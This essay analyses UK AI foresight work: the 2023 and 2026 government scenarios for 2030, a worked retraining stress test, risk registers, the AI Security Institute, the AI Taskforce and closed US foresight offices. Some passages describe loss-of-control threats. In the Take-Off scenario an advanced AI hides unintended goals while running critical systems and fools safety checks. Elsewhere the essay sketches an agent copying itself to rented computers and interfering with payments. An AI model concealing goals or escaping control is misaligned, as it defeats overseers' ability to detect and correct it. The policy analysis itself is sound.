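The UK government (2023) published a discussion paper on 25 October 2023, shortly before its AI Safety Summit. In an annex, it summarised the five scenarios and promised a full report "shortly". The full report is dated January 2024, but the government did not add it to the summit paper's web page until 28 April 2025. The page's update log does not include a reason for the delay. A general election brought a new party to power in July 2024, which may have contributed to the delay, but the report was already six months old by then.

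The delay made the scenarios less useful to outside readers, because each one listed "key turning points in 2025" and a third of that year had passed before they were published. One turning point in the AI Disappoints scenario was an "AI bust" in which investors fled. But the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. The office published the replacement set on 15 June 2026, less than 14 months after the original.

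### The 2026 revision

For the new scenarios, the Government Office for Science kept the old critical uncertainties but separated job displacement from adoption, because employers can use AI widely without replacing their staff. It also replaced the either-or choices with scores from 1 to 5. These scores are relative to what seemed plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI is substantially better than it was in 2026.

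Six uncertainties with five possible scores each allow 15,625 combinations. The office describes reviewing and rewriting its earlier scenarios rather than sorting through them all, and four of the five new scenarios have a clear predecessor. In the table, a high score for access means many companies compete at the frontier and good models are cheap and open.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
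|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of 3, without explaining the difference.

The scenarios follow three trajectories for capability. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, although it writes nearly all code. In Slow Burn, legal limits and public opposition restrict the use of AI, and a fall in the market for AI companies temporarily slows growth. In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts chip supplies, so businesses turn to cheaper models that anyone can download. Chinese systems become the standard choice outside the United States and Europe, and criminals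 also benefit from the open models.

In the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, progress continues at its recent pace, and AI can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or more. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most work, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply nearly the whole market, and only half of the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. Consumers then spend less, which cancels almost all the growth that AI would otherwise have brought.

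Take-Off is the only scenario in which progress accelerates. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The most advanced system acquired goals during training that its developers did not intend, and it hides them while running critical systems. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels.

Even Take-Off is slower than some published forecasts. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates earlier, and all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is two years before the scenario's leap in capability. A department could test a plan against all five scenarios without learning how the plan would work if that leap came in 2027 or 2028. It could fix this fairly easily by running Take-Off again with earlier dates.

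### What the office changed its mind about

The least dramatic scenario changed the most. In AI Disappoints, AI still struggles with complex reasoning in 2030 and most jobs are unaffected. In its successor, Slow Burn, many office workers spend their days managing several AI agents. By 2026 the Government Office for Science considered that AI already worked with high autonomy and surpassed experts in some fields. So within three years, AI had already exceeded the old set's lower limit for 2030.

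The office also changed its view of which jobs are at risk. In the 2023 scenario "AI Disrupts the Workforce", specialised systems, robots and self-driving vehicles replaced both drivers and accountants. In Transformation Economy, general-purpose AI takes over work that people can do remotely, while jobs that require manual work or a human presence are less affected. An official relying on the older scenario might have trained taxi drivers for office jobs that the newer one puts at risk. The office also raised the scenario's adoption score from 3 to 5, but that looks more like correcting an inconsistency, since AI could hardly cause mass job losses unless many firms used it.

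The scenarios have also become more pessimistic about control. "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", the main predecessor of Take-Off, featured a system that had passed the agreed safety checks, although some experts suspected that the checks no longer worked. That scenario scored 4 for safety. In Take-Off the suspicions are correct and the score is 1. The UK government wrote in 2023 that it could not rule out an existential threat from AI but that many experts thought one highly unlikely. The key findings of the 2026 report include a risk of "potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene.

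At the same time, the office added a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities. It had deliberately excluded largely favourable futures from the 2023 set.

### A retraining programme in five futures

A full stress test of the earlier example, a programme that retrains redundant office staff for other office jobs, needs a few more details. Suppose that the courses last a year and that the aim is for 70% of trainees to be in work within six months of finishing, on at least 80% of their old pay. The Government Office for Science provides a grid for testing such a policy. For each scenario, officials ask what would help or hinder the policy, whether it would count as a success in 2030, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. The 2026 narratives suggest the following answers:

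| Scenario | Jobs open to trainees | Likely result | Change to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Most sectors still hiring, but few new kinds of job | May meet the jobs target but miss the pay target | Admit young people who cannot find a first job |
| Open Frontier | Health and education little affected; few well-paid new roles | May meet the jobs target but miss the pay target | Move places towards health and education |
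| Augmented Growth | Many new roles in AI companies and in overseeing AI | Meets both | Check who would have found work anyway |
| Transformation Economy | Mainly care, hospitality and construction, on much lower pay | Misses both | Replace office courses and add income support |
| Take-Off | Mainly manual and face-to-face work | Misses both | Put income support first |

The programme has a weakness even in Slow Burn, the scenario where AI does least. Many firms stop hiring junior staff instead of dismissing anyone, and graduates who never got a first job would not qualify for training because they have not lost a job.

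The targets could also mislead. Suppose that in Augmented Growth 75% of trainees find work, but 70% would have done so without the course. In Transformation Economy, 60% find work when only 50% would have otherwise. The programme makes twice as much difference in Transformation Economy, yet it meets the jobs target only in Augmented Growth. A department that looked only at the target would expand the programme in Augmented Growth and might close it in Transformation Economy, where it helped more. To avoid this, the department would need to compare trainees with similar people who did not take the course. Even that comparison could overstate the programme's benefit when jobs are scarce, because some trainees would be taking jobs that other applicants would have got.

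In the Transformation Economy scenario, large job losses begin suddenly in 2029, so someone who starts a one-year course that January has to look for work in the very different job market of 2030. Income tax revenue also falls while welfare spending rises, leaving the treasury short of money just when more people need help. The department should settle the emergency funding before 2029.

In 2024 the Government Office for Science recommended wider AI skills as a "low regret" measure, one worth taking in all its scenarios. It also advised policymakers to plan for permanent job losses by considering retraining, workers' rights, taxation and income inequality. The newer scenarios weaken the case for relying on skills. In Take-Off, most people can no longer contribute much through cognitive work, however well they are trained. Knowing how AI works might still protect them from fraud and disinformation.

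The 2026 guidance suggests that departments also ask whether their proposal would make some scenarios more likely. If the state pays to retrain people only after they lose their jobs, it may make dismissing them slightly easier. Paying employers to train existing staff to supervise AI could have the opposite effect and push the country towards Augmented Growth. Another suggested exercise is backcasting, in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards from it. If they want most displaced workers to be in decent jobs by 2030, they can work out when colleges would have to start offering more places in nursing or construction.

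#### Early signs

AI's capabilities are the same in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, so the department could not use them to tell which scenario Britain was heading for. Adoption is only a little more helpful. About half of firms have adopted AI in Augmented Growth and a majority have in Transformation Economy, so a survey result of 50% would not show which scenario was closer. In 2026, about one in four British firms used AI, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it.

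Better signs would be a collapse in junior vacancies while demand for experienced staff held up, a fall in the share of redundant workers who find another job, and lower pay for those who do. How much independence firms give AI could be an earlier warning. The Government Office for Science cites an AI Security Institute study of more than 1,000 public interfaces through which AI systems use outside tools. It found that between December 2024 and July 2025, new finance interfaces increasingly let the systems transfer assets and make trades, while earlier ones had mostly let them read and analyse data.

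The department could turn these signs into a rule. If fewer than 60% of trainees found work for two quarters in a row while junior vacancies kept falling, it would stop opening office courses and release the income-support money. An ordinary recession, or the market fall in Slow Burn, could also trigger the rule, so officials would first need to check whether jobs that AI can do were disappearing faster than others. Hiring has already slowed more in those jobs, but the office sees limited evidence that AI is the cause.

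### Leaving out British policy

Both sets omit any new policy from the British government, which makes sense for a stress test. If Transformation Economy already included a large retraining scheme, officials could not use it to find out what such a scheme would add.

But assuming that the government would do nothing before 2030 also makes the scenarios less realistic, and the Government Office for Science itself called this "implausible". Ministers facing mass unemployment would almost certainly respond, perhaps with higher benefits or limits on dismissals, and their response would change how employers and voters behaved. The scenarios are therefore better for comparing policies than for judging how bad 2030 is likely to be.

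The 2026 set does not completely follow the rule either. In Augmented Growth, the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. Britain is a member, so its government must have helped produce the scenario's high scores for security and cooperation. An official who tested a proposal for international standards against this scenario would find much of the work already done.

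### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Without likelihoods for the Government Office for Science's scenarios, officials have little basis for setting priorities. Suppose a department can spend £1 billion on retraining or on income support, with these invented benefits in billions of pounds:

| | Limited job losses | Mass job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 2 | 0.5 |
| Income support | 1 | 3 |

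If the probability of mass job losses is *p*, retraining has an average benefit of 2 − 1.5*p* and income support has one of 1 + 2*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 29%, so the department should choose retraining below that figure and income support above it.

An official who has no probability for mass job losses might estimate one by counting scenarios. Only one of the five 2023 scenarios involves them, which would give 20% and favour retraining. Two of the 2026 scenarios do, which would give 40% and favour income support. Counting would therefore reverse the decision, even though neither count is evidence of what will happen, because the mix of scenarios came from a vote for variety and later efforts at balance.

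The official could instead split the money equally, for a benefit of 1.5 if job losses are limited and 1.75 if they are not. That is sensible for someone who has no idea of the odds. But if the probability of mass job losses were only 5%, splitting the money would bring an average benefit of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for retraining alone.

Defenders of scenarios without probabilities reply that numbers narrow thinking. A minister who sees "5%" next to Take-Off may stop reading, and the most likely scenario can become the only one anyone plans for. The numbers might also be unreliable. Experts consulted in 2023 gave dates for an initial AGI that ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. The UK government complained that quantitative forecasts often draw on a narrow group of experts and omit influences such as regulation and public acceptance, though it thought they were stronger when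 combined with qualitative work.

It is also hard to assign probabilities to the five scenarios because they overlap, and the office expects the real future to mix elements of several. The probabilities would therefore not have to add up to 100%, and the chance that any one scenario comes true in every detail is close to zero.

But readers still judge likelihood when a report leaves it out. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. They asked another group how likely such a break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although the combination cannot be likelier than the break alone. The extra detail made the story more convincing. A well-written scenario could mislead officials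 in the same way.

The office expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, which implies that Open Frontier, in which many companies compete, is one of the less likely scenarios. The British government already rates the likelihood of each risk in its national risk register.

Peter Scoblic, a strategic foresight researcher, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, proposed combining the two methods in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), a *Foreign Affairs* article. A team would first write scenarios without worrying about their likelihood. It would then look for nearer-term events that would suggest which scenario was approaching, turn them into clusters of precise questions, and ask skilled forecasters for probabilities. As the answers came in, officials could adjust their plans.

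For the retraining programme, one question might be whether junior office vacancies in Britain will fall below half their 2025 level by December 2028. Suppose officials start with a 30% probability of mass job losses by 2030. They think vacancies have a 70% chance of falling that far if mass losses are coming and a 20% chance if they are not. If vacancies fall that far, the probability of mass job losses rises to (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 60%. If they do not, it drops to about 14%. At 30%, retraining and income support looked almost equally good, but at either 60% or 14% the better choice would be fairly clear.

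Forecasters could estimate the chance of that fall in vacancies long before December 2028, and a sharp rise in their estimate would be a warning. The method works less well for dangers that leave no visible trace. In Take-Off, the leading system hides its goals so well that incidents look isolated and repairs appear to work. Forecasting questions about published safety incidents might then give officials false reassurance. That is a good reason to keep the scenario in the set even if forecasters give it a low probability.

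A reasonable compromise would be to leave the five narratives without probabilities and forecast the factors behind them. The three capability trajectories overlap much less than the full scenarios do, so forecasters could assign them probabilities that add up to 100% and forecast unemployment separately. This would give officials some guidance on spending.

### Use by departments

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. Thirteen departments and other government bodies, including the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence, took part in workshops for the new set. This is good evidence that officials are interested, but it comes from the office that produced the scenarios and does not show that the scenarios changed any decision.

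The most detailed example is from the Department of Health and Social Care. Its staff assumed that AI would be highly capable and selected the scenarios Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, leaving out both scenarios in which progress slows. They described their selection as the most relevant scenarios, but it also meant that they did not test what would happen if AI proved less useful to the health service than expected. They extended the three scenarios further into the future and examined the effects on patients, staff, care and equity. They then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, and used the answers to improve the scenarios.

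The case study presents the work as a way to test current strategies and find actions that would work in several futures. It describes a more detailed set of health scenarios as the result, but does not identify a strategy, budget or regulation that the department changed. The department was already using the new scenarios before their publication in June 2026, so it may have made such a change later.

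## Britain's AI risk registers, AI Security Institute and central AI Taskforce

The Government Office for Science can give departments five scenarios for 2030, but it cannot make departments prepare for any of them. Other parts of the British government have more influence. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of departments, keeps a register of national risks and assigns each risk to a department to manage. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models and briefs ministers on the results. Since July 2026, an AI Taskforce has worked alongside the prime minister's staff.

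### The risk registers

Officials assess the most serious risks to the country in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publish a public version, the National Risk Register. Tech Monitor reports that the government had issued the register every two years since 2008, and that AI first appeared in the 2023 edition, launched by Oliver Dowden. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) says that officials now reassess risks more often. The next edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), followed 18 months later.

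*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes how the government assesses and plans for the risks on its register. A lead department estimates each risk's impact and its likelihood of occurring within the next two to five years, and independently chaired expert panels review the estimates. Each entry also includes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of the risk that is still plausible. Officials derive planning assumptions from these scenarios and check whether the country's 23 response capabilities could cope. In 2026 a dedicated team challenged the results of that check for the first time, with support from the Government Office for Science.

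Planning for a risk in this way can lead to substantial preparation, as it has for pandemics. The government has a preparedness strategy backed by about £1 billion of health protection measures (Defence Online, 2026), and it has run its largest ever pandemic exercise. But a register can also direct preparation towards the wrong event. Before Covid-19, the government's worst-case pandemic scenario was a form of influenza. Officials have since widened their planning to cover all five routes of transmission. They are also considering whether to use several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027, which would bring the register closer to foresight teams' scenario methods.

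The UK government treats AI itself as a chronic risk, meaning one that gradually weakens the country's economy, security or way of life. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has kept a separate AI risk register.

| | National Risk Register | Chronic Risks Analysis | AI risk register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Cabinet Office, with a lead department for each risk | Cabinet Office and Government Office for Science | Science department, at least until July 2026 |
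| Period | Two to five years | Medium to long term | Not stated by ministers |
| Revision | Editions in 2023, 2025 and 2026; rolling updates to the classified version | First edition in July 2025 | Not stated by ministers |
| Public access | Yes, apart from classified details | Yes | Ministers have described its scope but not its ratings |
| Effect of an entry | Emergency planning and checks on capabilities | Information for policymakers and emergency planners | Not stated by ministers |

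The AI risk register includes scenarios for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next National Risk Register would include them too. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a record of written answers, shows that Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, pointed to the other two documents in reply but did not promise to include the scenarios.

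The July edition added seven risks. The Cabinet Office's list of changes includes cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, large failures of digital systems and interference in democracy, but not loss of control. Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. AI could contribute to many of these events, so the register may help the country prepare for some of AI's effects.

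The government has reasonable grounds for leaving AI among the chronic risks. Nobody has seen a large-scale loss of control, so a single worst-case scenario would be mostly guesswork, and general preparations such as backup power for hospitals help whether a storm or an AI system has cut off the electricity. But a separate entry would require some planning that general preparation does not. If the scenario were an AI agent that copies itself to rented computers in several countries and interferes with payments, a lead department would have to find out who can order a data centre to shut down, how officials would communicate if they could not trust their own networks, and which foreign governments they would need to call.

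Low probability is not an obvious reason to leave AI operating outside human control off the register. The median estimate in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey was a 33% chance of this happening within ten years, which would mean about an 18% chance within five if the risk were the same every year. Recent editions of the register have had five likelihood bands, and 18% falls in the second highest (5% to 25%). This is only a rough guide, and such an AI system would not necessarily cause a disaster, but the register contains many events that officials consider much less likely than that.

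The speed of change also makes "chronic" an awkward label. In *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Woollacott (2026) reports the AI Security Institute's estimates that the length of cyber task AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. Over two years, task length grows eightfold if it doubles every eight months, but about 28-fold if it doubles every five. A department that used the older rate would underestimate the change by a factor of more than three, even at the short end of the register's planning period.

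### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute began with a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. Sunak announced the institute that November, as The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) recounts. The institute is closer to a laboratory than a foresight unit. Its staff measure what current models can do, and the trends in those measurements help other officials judge what may come next.

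In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team began studying criminal misuse with the Home Office. Peter Kyle, the science secretary who made the change, wrote to Parliament that year that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In 2026 ministers still listed loss of control among the institute's subjects, although some observers had taken the new name to mean that it would stop studying whether AI itself might become uncontrollable.

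The AI Security Institute's researchers study whether models could evade human control and whether they tend to act against their developers' intentions. The institute also supports outside research into AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them, through a funding consortium called the Alignment Project, which has up to £27 million to distribute.

The institute's findings can reach ministers quickly. In April 2026 it found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially more capable at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). That month, in *AI cyber threats*, ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned businesses that AI was becoming able to do work that had previously required rare criminal expertise. The warning was useful, but it concerned a model that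 already existed.

The institute looked further ahead in November, when its directors wrote to the new prime minister about AI that improves itself without human involvement (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They said this prospect had come "a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They were highly uncertain, but believed that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

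Such warnings depend on the institute's access to new models, which companies can withhold. If a company withholds a model that breaks with the trend, the institute's measurements will look more reassuring than they should. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had kept its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models, and in the summer of 2026 the commentator Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was still urging the government to deliver it.

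### What ministers could name

Several members of Parliament asked what the government was doing with this evidence. In January 2026 one asked what steps it was taking to develop safety mechanisms for AGI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior science minister, answered that AGI "must be taken seriously" and that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid progress. The only specific activity he mentioned in his full reply, available on Parallel Parliament, was the institute's research.

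A more pointed question in February was about the mechanisms for coordinating preparedness for loss of control across government. In his March answer, also in Parallel Parliament, Narayan described the institute's research and the Alignment Project but did not name a committee, an emergency plan, an exercise or an official in charge. The same day, he told another questioner that the government was taking a "long-term, science-led approach", a phrase Parallel Parliament also records from January.

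If ministers had secret plans for AI that they could not describe, they could still have confirmed that the plans existed. The government discloses that it has secret plans for other emergencies. It has announced that it is revising its classified "War Books", the plans for responding to direct threats to the country, which it last updated in 2004. It has also announced a home defence exercise for 2027 in which ministers and hundreds of officials will practise responding to hybrid attacks.

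The government has been much more specific about growth. In January 2025, Keir Starmer's government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and agreed to take forward all 50 recommendations. According to a progress report in January 2026, 38 had been met.

| | Growth | Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated targets | At least 20 times more public AI computing power by 2030; AI training for 10 million workers by 2030 | A G20 agreement on AI in 2027; a national cyber plan on 9 December 2026 |
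| Money | £2 billion for the action plan in the 2025 spending review | £500 million in the 2026 Budget for AI testing, cyber defence and protecting public services, on top of an earlier £200 million |
| Ownership | Departments responsible for individual actions | Lead departments for emergencies on the National Risk Register; no named owner for loss of control in ministers' answers |

Spending on growth and spending on preparedness overlap. The action plan recommended continued support for the AI Security Institute, and better cyber defences help companies as well as the state. The sums also cover different periods, and the government has not said how much of the £500 million is for testing advanced AI. Readers therefore cannot use the table to calculate a ratio of growth spending to preparedness spending.

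The difference in targets is clearer. A count of 38 actions is a poor measure of economic growth, since publishing a strategy can count for as much as building a supercomputer. But it lets Parliament ask about the other 12. Preparedness could have similar targets. For example, the government could require every department to test its emergency plans against the Take-Off scenario by the end of 2027, and publish how many had done so.

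The action plan called for a horizon-scanning team whose main job would be to spot AI products that public services could use. The same team could also watch for dangers at little extra cost.

### The AI Taskforce

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and reorganised AI policy within days. *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026), by the research and advisory firm Verdantix, reports that he broke up the science department and divided its work among two other departments and a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced on 24 July that this new office would contain an AI Taskforce.

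Narayan, now AI minister, attends Cabinet and leads the Taskforce politically. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. The Taskforce reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the head of the civil service. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that the government put a senior official, Ollie Ilott, in charge of it in August. If something goes wrong, it may be hard to tell which of them is accountable.

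Responsibility for the AI Security Institute moved to the same office. The Cabinet Office's announcement gives responsibility to the wider office and does not place the institute under Vallance, although Verdantix describes the move as a takeover by the Taskforce. On 30 November the institute's website still described it as part of the science department, though the page may have been out of date. The announcement did not mention the AI risk register, so it is unclear who now looks after the loss-of-control scenarios.

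The Taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and leads the adoption of AI across the public sector. Its stated remit is to transform public services and unlock growth. Narayan mentioned securing the country, but the announcement did not make the Taskforce responsible for preparing for more advanced AI. It also included no budget or dated targets for the Taskforce's other work.

#### The vaccine model

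Ministers took the 2020 Vaccine Taskforce as a model because it was a powerful unit with clear accountability to the prime minister. Vallance helped create it, and the venture capitalist Kate Bingham chaired it. Britain gave its first Covid-19 vaccination outside a trial about eight months after the government announced the unit.

The Vaccine Taskforce's most useful lesson for foresight may be how it dealt with uncertainty. It secured supplies of seven vaccines, most of them before anyone knew which would work. If each had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. An AI taskforce could likewise pay for several preparations at once, such as better tests, an income-support system and a way to shut down dangerous systems, and accept that it might never need some of them. The odds would be less favourable, though, because these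 measures address different problems and one cannot always replace another.

The Vaccine Taskforce also had a single goal that everyone could recognise, whereas the AI Taskforce has several, some of which may conflict. For example, a hospital trust helps the Taskforce show progress by adopting an AI system this year, but not by waiting six months for better tests.

### Closer to power, closer to the news

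By the end of November, AI risk had become a daily political issue. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would commit countries to human control of AI, public benefit, openness about risks and independent checks on developers.

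This is good evidence for moving AI policy to the centre of government. In March a minister could not name a body that coordinated preparation for loss of control. Now the prime minister chairs a committee that could coordinate it, and the institute's letter became public the day after it was dated. Burnham has also ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, which a science minister would have found much harder to do. Loss of control could affect banks, hospitals and the armed forces at once, so no single department is obviously responsible for preparing for it.

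But the institute already had a route to the prime minister before the reorganisation, because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also Starmer's AI adviser. The attack and the rapid progress of AI might have received the same attention under the old arrangement.

The events of that week also show how daily politics can narrow the work. The letter was about AI that might escape human control, but most of the domestic measures in the announcement concerned cyberattacks: the review of defences, a bill on essential services and the cyber plan due on 9 December. Two days later Narayan advised people to open a second bank account in case of an attack (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). Better cyber defences might also slow down a hostile AI system, but they would not help the government decide what to do about one that its own departments relied on, or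 about mass unemployment.

People who could be working on those problems may also spend their time on the latest incident. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a meeting request made in July, the month of the reorganisation. The committee's letter does not prove that the reorganisation caused the delay.

The institute's independence could also suffer, because the office that promotes AI in public services is now responsible for the institute that tests AI for danger. Burnham asked the institute to publish its November letter, which supported his case for international action. A harder test of its independence would be finding a serious flaw in a system that the Taskforce had just installed in hundreds of hospitals.

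Britain has lost units for long-term thinking at the centre of government before. Edward Heath created the Central Policy Review Staff in 1971 to give the Cabinet advice that looked beyond individual departments' concerns. In 1982 someone leaked its paper on long-term public spending, which included the idea of replacing the National Health Service with private insurance. The paper embarrassed Margaret Thatcher, and she closed the unit after winning the 1983 election. Being at the centre gave the unit access to four prime ministers, but also meant voters could mistake its options for the government's intentions.

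The AI Security Institute does work that is harder to replace, and companies and foreign governments value its tests. But it has no founding law, so a prime minister can move or close it without a vote in Parliament. A law could give it a protected budget, a duty to report every year on future risks, and the right to publish without ministers' permission. The institute could then stay close to the prime minister with less risk that a successor would suppress its findings.

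## Three American foresight offices that were closed

A founding law might not be enough to save the AI Security Institute, though. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995, but has never repealed the law. In 2025 the Trump administration closed two other offices that studied the long term, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in March and the intelligence agencies' Strategic Futures Group in August.

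| | Office of Technology Assessment | Strategic Futures Group | Office of Net Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Explain the likely effects of new technology | Describe how the world might change over 15 to 20 years | Compare American military strength with rivals', up to 30 years ahead |
| Client | Committees of Congress | The president, especially a new one, and the public | The Secretary of Defense |
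| Size | About 140 permanent staff and $22 million a year | No official figure given at closure | About 12 staff and $10–20 million a year |
| Legal basis | Its own act of Congress | A unit within a council that Congress had established | A Defense Department directive |
| Output | About 750 studies, mostly public | A public report about every four years | Secret assessments and commissioned studies |
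| End | Congress withdrew its funding | The Director of National Intelligence abolished it | The Secretary of Defense abolished it by memo |

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Before 1972, Congress had to judge the executive branch's projects, such as a supersonic airliner, largely on the executive branch's own evidence. The new Office of Technology Assessment gave it independent experts. When a committee requested a study, a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, decided whether to approve it. Staff then assembled a panel of outside experts and interested groups, sent drafts out for review, and published a report that set out options for Congress without recommending one. In 1985 the agency examined artificial intelligence research as part of a study of information technology. Another study that year looked at how automation would change office work up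 to 2000.

In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress, ending 40 years of Democratic control of the House of Representatives. They had promised to shrink the government and wanted to begin with Congress. Their leaders argued that the Office of Technology Assessment was slow and duplicated work that other bodies could do, and some thought it favoured Democrats. The House voted narrowly to keep a smaller version, but the Senate voted against it, and the office closed in September 1995.

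The complaint about speed was fair. Studies often took 18 months or more and House terms last two years, so a representative who requested a study in the first month of a term might receive it only a few months before the next election.

The claim of duplication was weaker. The Congressional Research Service mostly wrote shorter briefings, and Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, mostly reviewed existing programmes. The auditor began assessing technology, as a trial, in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team only in 2019. Another body could therefore do the work, but Congress went without most of it for years.

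The charge of bias grew partly out of a dispute over President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The physicist Ashton Carter concluded in a 1984 paper for the office that a near-perfect shield was too unlikely to serve as a basis for national policy. Pentagon officials demanded that the office withdraw the paper, but the office asked outside experts to review it and then stood by it. The United States still has no such shield four decades later, which supports Carter's judgement.

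The office could look partisan even if every report was fair. Democrats chaired every House committee until January 1995, a few months before the office closed, so many of its requests came from them and its choice of subjects reflected their interests. A rule giving the minority party a fixed share of the studies might have earned the office more Republican defenders.

*Gingrich Said To Be Pro-Science but Anti-Expertise* (Mika, 2012) collects the views of several critics of the closure, including Bruce Bartlett, an economist who had worked for Reagan. Bartlett accused Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, of dismantling the institutions whose staff could recognise "a harebrained idea when they saw it". But hostility to science is a poor explanation for Gingrich's decision. Mika also notes that Nicholas Thompson of the *New Yorker* rated Gingrich's science and technology policies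 the best among the 2012 Republican presidential candidates, despite the closure. Gingrich thought that members of Congress could consult scientists directly. This is quicker and cheaper than running an office, but it lets members pick scientists who will give the answer they want.

The office's supporters credit its study of the Social Security Administration's computer purchases with saving $368 million, enough to fund the office for more than 16 years. Congress might have found the problem some other way, so the office may not deserve all the credit. Any savings were in another agency's budget and did little to protect the office, whereas Republican leaders could immediately announce a $22 million cut by closing it.

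The office's clients were also losing power. Gingrich, the new Speaker, shifted authority from committee chairs to himself and cut House committee staff by a third. He had no personal use for the studies and could therefore close the office, even though many of the people who had requested them wanted to keep it.

Because the 1972 law is still in force, Congress could reopen the office by funding it. Supporters have tried several times. In 2019 a House committee proposed $6 million for a restart, but the final budget left it out.

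### The Strategic Futures Group

The National Intelligence Council writes the American intelligence agencies' joint judgements for the president and other senior officials. In 1997 it published the first *Global Trends*, a report on how the world might change over the following 15 years or so. New editions followed about every four years, around the time a president took office, and the council's Strategic Futures Group eventually took over the series. For each edition, analysts consulted academics, businesses and foreign officials, described the main trends, and usually wrote a set of scenarios. The seventh edition, in 2021, looked ahead to 2040.

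Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, abolished the group in August 2025 as part of a wider reorganisation. Her office (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, announced that it would shrink by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year (ODNI, 2025). ODNI's *Fact Sheet* alleged that the group had neglected its original purpose and that members of a "deep state" had used it to promote a partisan agenda. Gabbard's staff had also reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it violated professional standards of analysis and promoted an agenda contrary to all of President Trump's national security priorities.

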